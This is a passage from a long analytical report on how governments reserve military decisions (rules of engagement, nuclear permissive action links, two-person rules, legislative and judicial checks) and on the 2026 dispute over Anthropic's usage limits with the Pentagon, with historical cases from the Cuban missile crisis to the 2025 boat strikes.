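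Such a chain of approvals cannot make an unlawful strike lawful. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, orders to fire on shipwrecked people are clearly illegal, although the administration maintains that the operation was lawful. Roza (2026) reported in *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* that the campaign had killed at least 240 people by November 2026.

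Officials could classify the same boat and cargo as a matter for the coast guard or as a military target, and their choice also affects who may approve an attack. Under the 2005 standing rules, troops supporting a counterdrug operation may use force only in self-defence unless the Secretary directs otherwise. The administration designated the trafficking groups as terrorist organisations and described the strikes as national self-defence.

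### Riot-control agents, landmines and cyber operations

Some reservations apply to a means of warfare wherever forces might use it. Executive Order 11850, which President Ford signed in 1975, requires the president's advance approval before US forces use riot-control agents in war. The order limits them to defensive uses that save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners, rescuing downed aircrews or responding when an enemy hides behind civilians. In the sample request for pepper spray, a combatant commander could decide because the problem was crime around a base. If the task force wanted the spray for use in war, the president would have to decide.

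Ford's order remains in force. It began as an ordinary executive directive, but a president would now find it unusually hard to drop. When the Senate consented in 1997 to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids riot-control agents as a method of warfare, it attached a condition that the president must not alter or eliminate the order.

The United States has never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so an administration can change its policy on them by issuing a new document. In 2014 Obama barred their use outside the Korean peninsula. In 2020 the Trump administration let combatant commanders approve mines that destroy or deactivate themselves, anywhere in the world, in exceptional circumstances. Biden restored the Korean limit in 2022. In December 2025 Hegseth reportedly reversed Biden's policy and gave officials 90 days to write a new one that would lift the geographic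 limit and return the decision to combatant commanders.

Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20 of October 2012 required the president's approval for any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. The directive, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, let the Secretary of Defense take limited emergency action against an attack if there was no time to get approval.

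The directive's trigger for presidential approval, like the trigger in Israel's Basic Law, depended on a forecast of the consequences, since malware written to shut down one air-defence radar might spread to a hospital. In 2018 Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, under which the president can delegate defined missions to the Secretary of Defense, who then approves operations without returning to the White House each time. Congress made this easier that year by classing clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from needing a presidential finding.

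The Biden administration revised the memorandum in 2022 and reportedly kept most of the delegation. The memorandum's text is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which cyber operations still need the president's approval.

### NATO rules and British war books

In NATO, the North Atlantic Council authorises rules of engagement. Every member government has a seat on the council, which decides by consensus, so a single government can block a rule. Commanders send requests for rules up the military chain, and the alliance's Military Committee advises the council. Governments can then add "caveats" that forbid their own troops to do something the alliance's rules permit.

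NATO's catalogue of rules is not public, but the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides an unclassified one in a similar numbered format. Series 50 covers crossing borders, series 80 landmines, series 121 riot-control agents and series 131 computer network operations. The drafters of a mission's rules pick the ones they need and fill in blanks for details such as range, weapon type or nationality. They can also mark a rule as "retained" by a particular commander, which means nobody lower in the chain of command may use it without that commander's approval.

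The approval for a retained rule may cover one case or a whole period, area or mission. A rule that seems to require approval for every strike can therefore be satisfied by one advance approval for a month of strikes. To prevent this, the drafters would have to specify how much a single approval may cover.

Under the handbook, if a mission's rules do not mention an action, commanders must assume they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. The US standing rules for operations abroad have the opposite default. The handbook's default makes drafting harder, because the drafters have to think of everything the force may need.

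Countries in the same force may also treat rules of engagement differently. Some armies regard them as orders and others only as guidance, and national laws differ on whether soldiers may use deadly force to protect property. Cole and colleagues recommend a table that shows each country's rules side by side. A drone that passes from one country's crew to another's would need the same information, since the second crew may need approval for something the first could do without it.

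British governments developed another kind of list, the war book. The first dates from before the First World War, and departments used it in August 1914 to send telegrams they had already drafted. The Cold War version set out the steps for moving the country from peace to war, such as calling up reservists, dispersing aircraft and taking control of transport. It listed which department was responsible for each step and which steps needed approval from the cabinet or other ministers. Officials rehearsed these decisions in exercises, often with civil servants playing the ministers.

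Ministers reserved many steps that killed nobody, because an opponent could mistake preparation for an attack and because measures such as mobilisation would disrupt ordinary life. A modern list that covers only the firing of weapons would leave out steps that an opponent could misread. For example, moving 500 armed drones to a border during a crisis might do more to start a war than firing a single shot.

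### How easily an executive can change its own list

A president can avoid a list's limits without rewriting the list. In 2016 the Obama administration classed the Libyan city of Surt as an "area of active hostilities", which exempted it from the 2013 rules. Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8* quotes a count of 420 airstrikes there after August 2016 and concludes that officials can easily reclassify a place when it suits them. The 2022 White House memorandum required the president to make that decision in writing, which left a record but still let the president decide where his own limits applied.

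The 2013 and 2017 texts also preserve the president's power to approve action that does not follow them. Such a clause is sensible for unforeseen emergencies, but it also means the rules bind the president's subordinates and not the president.

New orders can arrive in almost any form. In April 2026 Trump announced on social media that the Navy was to "shoot and kill" any boat laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, with "no hesitation", as The Western Journal's *Trump Gives Navy a Shoot-on-Sight Order a Day After Firing its Leader* (2026) reported. The post specified an action and a trigger but gave no guidance on how a crew should distinguish a minelayer from a fishing boat. The December 2025 memorandum on drones over American military sites was more orderly. It replaced about ten older memoranda and gave commanders on the ground more discretion, according to the Department of War's *Fact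 Sheet*. Working from one clear document instead of reconciling ten probably lets commanders act faster and make fewer mistakes.

Secrecy makes these changes harder to notice. The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties group, points out that the Obama and Trump strike rules became public in 2016 and 2021, with redactions, only after it and the New York Times sued. A statute now requires the president to report to Congress any changes in the legal and policy frameworks for using force, but it does not give Congress the power to stop them.

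Frequent revision is a practical problem for any machine that has to follow the list. A targeting system loaded with Biden's rules on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, would have been working from a cancelled list ten days later. Its operators would have needed an authenticated update, and the system would have needed a way to detect that its rules were no longer in force.

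## How reservations are enforced

Even a directive that a president can replace within days has to bind everyone below the president until then. Governments enforce their reservations with coded locks, rules requiring two people to act together, courts martial, legislatures and judges. In 2026 an American software company tried to use a contract to hold the Pentagon to the company's own limits, and the Pentagon banned the company's products.

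### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe, where the United States officially kept custody of its nuclear bombs. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who went with them, remembered seeing German aircraft standing ready with American bombs on board. He recalled that the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

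Agnew took the problem to Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, and Sandia developed a coded switch. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to fitting "permissive links" to the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

A permissive action link blocks part of a nuclear bomb's arming process until someone enters the right code. The crew can guard, move and load the bomb without the code, which a higher headquarters keeps and sends only when it releases the weapon for use. Later versions had longer codes and locked up after a few wrong guesses. The lock can stop a thief, a rebellious crew or an ally that seizes the bombs, but not anyone who has the code. If a president has predelegated use to a commander who also holds the codes, the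 lock restrains only that commander's subordinates.

Many officers disliked the locks because a code might not get through in wartime, or the mechanism might jam. Strategic Air Command and the Navy, whose main forces were outside the 1962 order, resisted them longest. The Navy argued that nobody could steal a missile from a submerged submarine and that messages to submarines were unreliable. Until 1997, American ballistic missile submarines had no lock that depended on a code from outside the submarine. The Royal Air Force secured its last nuclear bombs, retired in 1998, with a key much like one for a bicycle lock, according to a 2007 BBC investigation.

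The Minuteman, a land-based missile, had a coded lock on its launch system. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer turned analyst, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros. According to Blair, the launch crews' checklist required them, until 1977, to confirm that the dials showed only zeros. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. The public record doesn't settle the dispute. If Blair was right, the lock failed because Strategic Air Command, which it was supposed to restrain, also chose the code.

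### Two-person rules and authenticated orders

Some people must have the means to fire nuclear weapons, so the United States has a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second centre normally has to do the same before any missile launches. This is a good defence against one disturbed or disloyal officer, but it does much less when both officers believe the same false message.

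Authentication guards against false orders. A launch order contains a code, which the crew's two officers compare with a sealed code from a safe that neither can open alone. The president also reads a code from a card so that officers at the Pentagon can confirm who is speaking. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in a 2010 memoir that President Clinton's staff lost the card around 2000 and that it was missing for months. During that time, the president might have been unable to prove his identity.

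A valid code proves to the crew that the order came from the president, but not that the order is lawful or sensible.

### Military law

An officer who fires without a required approval has disobeyed an order, and a court martial can punish that even if the shot did no harm. Under the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, the maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer in wartime is death. Courts martial presume that an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks punishment.

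The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Soldiers must refuse such an order, and obedience is no defence if they knew it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. A court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley in 1971 of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, although he said he was following orders. After Israeli border police killed nearly 50 Arab villagers in 1956 for breaking a curfew they had not heard about, an Israeli court wrote that the unlawfulness of a patently illegal order should fly "like a black flag" above it.

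This duty works better against atrocities than against decisions taken by the wrong office. A drone crew can see on screen that people have surrendered, but it usually can't tell whether the minister approved the strike. Unless the order carries some proof of approval, the crew has to trust the officer who passes on the order.

Punishment for exceeding authority can also fall on the wrong person. In 1972 the Air Force removed General John Lavelle, who commanded its operations in Vietnam, for bombing North Vietnam outside the rules of engagement, which allowed strikes only in response to enemy action. Lavelle's crews had filed false reports of enemy fire to make the raids look permissible. He was not court-martialled, but he retired with two stars instead of four. White House recordings that drew wider attention in 2007 showed that President Nixon had privately wanted the rules read more loosely.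 The false reports were still an offence, but the bombing itself apparently matched Nixon's wishes better than the written rules did. In 2010 President Obama nominated Lavelle posthumously for the lost rank, but the Senate did not confirm the nomination.

### Legislatures, inspectors and courts

The American system relies heavily on reports to Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and must withdraw them after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, unless Congress authorises the operation. Presidents of both parties have disputed that deadline or interpreted it narrowly. Another statute requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive military operation, such as a lethal strike outside a declared war zone. These reports come too late to prevent the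 first strike, but they let Congress object to further strikes.

Congress can do more by limiting funds. In 1973 it forbade spending on combat in Indochina after 15 August, and the American bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. Officials who spend money despite such a ban break the law themselves, so the ban also binds the people a president needs in order to act. But Nixon had vetoed an earlier cut-off and won six more weeks of bombing in the compromise, although the Watergate scandal had badly weakened him. A stronger president could have held out longer. Congress can also withhold smaller sums to get information. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the defence committees unedited video of the strikes on suspected drug boats.

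Inspectors general investigate their own departments. The Lavelle case began when an Air Force sergeant wrote to a senator about the false reports, and the service's inspector general went to Saigon to investigate. The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operational plans, but Congress must be told. The president can also remove the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. Legislators can ask contractors for information themselves. *This Week in Palantalk*, Banner and Backbone's newsletter on the software company Palantir, described an executive order in November 2026 that requires contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information.

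American judges rarely review military orders. In July 1973 a federal judge ruled that Congress had not authorised the bombing of Cambodia and ordered it to stop. An appeals court suspended the ruling, Justice William Douglas of the Supreme Court reinstated it, and the other justices overrode him the same day. The appeals court then decided that the case raised a political question, which judges should leave to the elected branches. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington gave the same reason for dismissing a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed.

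Courts in other countries have been more willing to limit military decisions. Examples include the German rulings on hijacked aircraft and a 2006 case in which Israel's Supreme Court reviewed the army's policy of killing suspected militants. The Israeli court required well-verified information before each strike and an independent investigation afterwards. American courts could set such conditions but have mostly chosen not to, because they think that the president has better information and has to act faster than they can.

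### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

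Anthropic argued that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not foresee what AI can do with information about Americans. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

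On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

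Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments like the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that government lawyers later told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

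Michael's memorandum claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that the company had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. Still, the arrangement Michael described would have made a company the approving office for a military action, with no minister above it.

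In practice, Anthropic could do little to enforce its limits. Once the department had installed Claude, the company could not see the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. If an officer had used Claude to direct armed drones, Anthropic might never have found out.

### The rulings on the Pentagon's ban

The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a separate court. One statute, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside the designation under that law. It also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The court left the department free to choose another supplier.

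The other statute, section 4713 of title 41, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under that law by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

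The statutes' wording explains only part of the difference between the rulings. The California court concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court attributed the ban to the contract dispute. The appeals judges were also reluctant to interfere. When they refused in April to suspend the ban, they did not want courts managing "how, and through whom, the Department of War secures vital AI technology" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of them questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

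Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the words around it in the statute. Otherwise, she argued, the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked. The National Law Review adds that, on the majority's reading, a company's ability to send out ordinary software updates might be enough to label it a risk.

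Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

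The ban on Claude in Defense Department work still stands. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's refusal may have kept its model out of the two uses, but it did not limit how the department uses other companies' models.

### What OpenAI agreed to

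OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI (2026) listed three "red lines" for the use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely resemble the limits Anthropic had refused to give up.

The contract language that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit relies on the government's own list of reserved decisions and adds nothing to it. If the Pentagon relaxes its directive on autonomous weapons, the contractual limit relaxes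 too, unless another term keeps the older rules in force.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone, and OpenAI operates its safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses). OpenAI says this setup lets it check for itself whether anyone crosses the red lines, which Anthropic could not do. But keeping the model off drones doesn't by itself keep it out of targeting decisions, because a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send them to drones that carry simpler software.

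Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff. The work is classified, so outsiders can't test that judgement. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", based on documents the Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Such a tool could still have a few firm limits, since most military requests are routine, but asking for few refusals gives a supplier a reason to make its filters permissive.

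### Should a supplier enforce such limits?

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic authority, since voters elect the president and did not elect Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". There is also a practical concern that a commander who has built a plan around a model needs to know it will work during the operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

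Anthropic's supporters see the limits as ordinary conditions of sale, which the Pentagon could reject by buying elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them banned, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

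The maker may also know best where its product fails. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers told the California court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them. The lawyers offered this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it is at least as good a reason to listen when the maker warns that a model is unfit to choose whom to kill.

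A supplier's claim to limit how its system is used is strongest when it concerns reliability. A manufacturer that says its model misidentifies targets too often is giving technical advice, and a government that ignores it takes on a known risk. The claim is weaker when the model could do the task well but the company thinks the use is wrong. The company may still refuse to sell for that use, but its refusal can't replace a law, because a competitor may accept the contract. Real-time exceptions are the hardest to defend, since they would involve a company executive, who holds no public office, in a decision during an operation. The supplier and the government should settle any limits before anyone depends on the system.

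OpenAI has moved towards a similar view of its role. In its July 2026 principles, it wrote that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* describes an initiative the company launched in August to give oversight bodies tools and expertise. A supplier can help inspectors understand its product, but they would also need sources that don't profit from selling it.

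A further problem is that a government can reserve a strike decision and still depend on a foreign company for the software that recommends the target. In November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal with the American company Palantir for Maven, which helps identify military targets, and its defence minister said that Poland would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone objected that keeping the servers in Poland doesn't settle who writes and updates the software.

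### When the leader breaks the rules

Most of these methods protect the top leader's control over the decision. A permissive action link keeps a bomb unusable until the president wants it used, and authentication makes the president's order harder to doubt. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

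In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told senators that officers could refuse an illegal nuclear order, but he did not know what would happen if the president insisted. A president can replace an officer who refuses, or pardon one who broke the rules. A court martial convicted Lieutenant Clint Lorance of murder in 2013 for ordering soldiers in Afghanistan to fire on unarmed men, and President Trump pardoned him in 2019. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, which probably include many military orders.

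Congress can still cut off funding or impeach a president, but both take weeks at best. Requiring a group to approve the decision works sooner. A German chancellor needs the cabinet's approval to send troops into several Länder, and Israel's prime minister needs ministers' votes to start a war. An American president needs no such approval to order a nuclear launch. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed that, for launches that do not respond to an attack, the Secretary of Defense certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is lawful. Their plan would give two more people a chance to stop a first strike, although the president appoints both and can dismiss either.

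## What happened when reserved decisions had to be made

Inquiries, archival records and news reports describe a few occasions when a reserved decision came up under pressure. Six of the best known range from Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba in 1962 to an American missile strike on an Iranian school in 2026. In most of them, the people on the spot were unsure who could decide, or what a superior had already approved.

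### Tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly moved troops and nuclear weapons to Cuba under General Issa Pliyev. He had missiles that could reach American cities, as well as short-range (tactical) weapons for fighting an invasion. *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), the November order that sent the tactical weapons home, lists six bombs, 12 warheads for Luna rockets and 80 for cruise missiles.

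Participants and historians disagree about whether Pliyev could at first use these weapons without asking Moscow. At a 1992 conference in Havana, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said that Moscow had approved their use in advance if American airborne troops landed. He presented a draft order that said this, but Malinovsky had never signed it. According to the National Security Archive, Gribkov and other veterans said that Malinovsky gave the permission orally before the commanders left for Cuba. Some historians think Pliyev never had this permission.

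The Soviet leaders met on the night of 22 October, while they waited for President Kennedy to announce that he knew about the missiles. They briefly considered using tactical weapons against an American landing, but Malinovsky suggested hearing the speech first, according to the summary of the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962). Notes of the meeting, published by the National Security Archive, record an instruction to bring Pliyev's troops to combat readiness, though the forces "initially should not use atomic weaponry", which left open what they should do later.

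Moscow took five days to remove the doubt. On 27 October, Malinovsky sent a telegram prohibiting Pliyev from using nuclear weapons carried by missiles, cruise missiles, Luna rockets or aircraft "without orders from Moscow", and ordered him to confirm receipt.

The units could physically fire the tactical weapons, so only that order restrained them. The United States did not invade, so nobody found out whether a unit under attack would have obeyed. On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba who could not reach Pliyev ordered a missile crew to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot. The telegram shows that a government can rule out predelegation during a crisis while its communications work, but not that the ban would have held in battle.

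### Submarine B-59

Also on 27 October, American ships dropped small signalling charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that Captain Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and unable to contact Moscow, furiously ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, translated by the National Security Archive, Savitsky then consulted two other officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

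The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the torpedo order controversial. Peace News compared it with accounts from two other Soviet officers and found that in all three, Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared and then changed his mind. Arkhipov often gets the credit for preventing a nuclear war, but in a 1997 talk he played down both his own role and how close Savitsky came to firing. According to the National Security Archive, he described a different danger after the submarine surfaced, when an American plane blinded the officers on the bridge with searchlights. He thought the captain might have dived by instinct, and then nobody would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or around it.

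The sources also disagree about the rule in force. According to Daily Kos (2003), which reposted material from a conference on the crisis, the crew's orders allowed them to use the torpedo if an attack made a hole in the hull. The National Security Archive reports that a weapons officer on another submarine warned the captain that the crew could not arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the consent of the two other senior officers. Depending on the source, then, the decision was delegated to the crew in advance, reserved to Moscow or shared on board. Malinovsky's telegram of that day would not have helped, because it went to the commander on land and did not mention torpedoes.

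Most of this evidence is memories recorded decades later, and it can't establish how close the crew came to firing. If the officers in these submarines had different understandings of who could decide to fire, that was dangerous in itself.

### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

When hijackers seized four American airliners on 11 September 2001, the procedures in force were designed for hijackers who wanted to land and negotiate. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, even a request for a fighter escort had to go from air traffic controllers up to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration, across to the Pentagon's command centre, up to the office of the Secretary of Defense and back down the military chain. Shooting down an airliner required an order from the president or the Secretary.

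On 11 September 2001, the military had nine minutes' warning of the first crash, the most it received for any of the four hijacked aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*, the general responsible for air defence over the continental United States told a subordinate to launch fighters and "get authorities later". The fighters could take off before approval came, but permission to fire took much longer.

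| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 | Fighters in Massachusetts receive the order to take off; the first airliner hits the World Trade Center within about a minute |
| 10:03 | United Flight 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorises an attack on an aircraft reported 80 miles away |
| 10:31 | The authorisation reaches the air-defence centre for the north-eastern United States |
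| 10:39 | Cheney tells Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld he believes fighters have shot down "a couple" of aircraft |

The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* explains that the aircraft Cheney approved as a target was Flight 93, which had already crashed. Officials were following a projected track. Around 10:30 Cheney gave the same approval for another aircraft, reported only a few miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. He also mistakenly believed that fighters had shot down two planes, according to the commission's account, which Reuters quoted.

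Cheney's authority was doubtful too, because the vice president is not in the chain of command. Graff (2019), in *Behind the 9/11 White House Order to Shoot Down U.S. Airliners*, finds it unclear whether anyone in the chain made the decision. Cheney and President Bush both said that Bush had approved the order beforehand, but the commission's timeline casts doubt on this, according to American RadioWorks' *The Shootdown Order*.

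The officers at the air-defence centre then did not pass the order to the pilots. On a recording quoted in American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*, one officer reads out the vice president's clearance to shoot, while the controllers report that the director of operations is saying no. The officers later said they had no specific target to give the pilots. The fighters circling Washington had orders only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. Meanwhile, other fighters took off from nearby Andrews air base with permission to fire at the lead pilot's discretion. The Secret Service had arranged this outside the military chain of command, and Bush and Cheney later said they had not known about it.

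A faster answer from Cheney would not have stopped Flight 93, because the military learned of that hijacking only after the crash. The hesitation at the air-defence centre may have protected the helicopter. The case is strong evidence that an approval can fail to take effect after a leader has given it, but weaker evidence about how long such decisions normally take, since the officials were improvising.

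### High-casualty strikes in Iraq, 2003

In the invasion of Iraq, Rumsfeld had to personally approve any strike expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet, reported that he received more than 50 such requests and approved them all, citing a July 2003 briefing by General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign. Coalition aircraft carried out over 20,000 strikes, so roughly one in 400 went to him for approval.

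Senator John Kerry also cited more than 50 approvals in a 2009 question to the Pentagon. He put the threshold for approval at 50 deaths (Common Dreams, 2009), but Human Rights Watch puts it at 30. British forces in the same war also used 30, which supports the lower figure.

In April 2003 British commanders believed that General Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali" for gassing Kurds, was in Basra, and they wanted to kill him. Planners expected 39 civilian casualties by day or 51 at night, not counting anyone inside the buildings they meant to bomb, so the divisional headquarters had to refer the request to Britain's national commander. The strike killed 17 civilians but not al-Majid, whom American forces captured that August.

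Other attacks on Iraqi leaders also failed. Human Rights Watch (2003) investigated the air war and concludes in the summary of its report, *Off Target*, that all 50 acknowledged strikes on leaders missed the people they were meant to kill, and that four of those strikes alone killed 42 civilians. Planners often located a leader by intercepting a satellite phone, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres. In a city, an area that size can contain dozens of homes.

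The 50 strikes on leaders and Rumsfeld's 50-odd approvals are separate counts. They probably overlap, but no published list shows by how much. Public accounts also do not record how long Rumsfeld spent on each request. President Bush spent several hours with advisers on 19 March before approving the first attack of the war, on a farm outside Baghdad where the CIA believed Saddam Hussein was staying. Saddam was not there, and the hours of discussion had not improved the intelligence.

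### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

The first American attack on a suspected drug boat is unusual because Hegseth, who held the authority to order it, described in public how he used that authority. In an interview that December, transcribed in the Reagan Foundation's *Keynote Discussion*, he said he had reserved the decision to himself because of the "strategic implications of the first few strikes". He received a briefing of 20 or 30 minutes, ordered the strike, watched it and left about five minutes later.

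Two men survived the first strike. About 45 minutes later, Admiral Frank Bradley, who was running the operation from North Carolina, ordered another, which killed them. In *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, Turse (2025) reports that Bradley first consulted his command's top lawyer. According to a lawmaker who heard Bradley's classified briefing, the lawyer considered the strike lawful and nobody in the room objected. Hegseth said he learned of the second strike a couple of hours later and supported it because the survivors "could still be in the fight" and might have had radios.

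Savage, Barnes and colleagues reported in *Hegseth ordered a lethal attack but not the killing of survivors* that Hegseth's written order did not address what to do about survivors. Five officials told them he gave Bradley no further orders during the operation. The Washington Post had reported an earlier spoken order to kill everyone on board, which Hegseth called "fabricated", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth cites ‘fog of war’ in defending follow-on strike* (2025).

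Bradley's authority depends on what Hegseth had approved. If Hegseth had approved destroying the boat with however many missiles it took, Bradley was carrying out a decision already made. If Hegseth had approved only a single attack, firing at a wreck with two people on it was a new decision based on new facts, and Hegseth had reserved such decisions to himself. The administration's statements did not settle which he had approved. Michigan Public's *White House defends strikes on boat survivors* (2025) quotes Trump denying involvement in the second strike on the same day that a Pentagon spokeswoman said Trump and Hegseth were "the ones directing these strikes".

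Hegseth had gone to another meeting, but Bradley had 45 minutes in which to ask him, so lack of time does not explain why nobody did. One more line in the order, requiring a new approval if anyone survived, would have made clear who had to decide.

Investigators have established little in public. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate armed services committee, said he had seen "no evidence of war crimes", and his counterpart in the House ended his inquiry, NOTUS reported. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began checking whether the boat strikes had followed the military's six-phase targeting process. The review will not cover whether the strikes were legal, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (2026).

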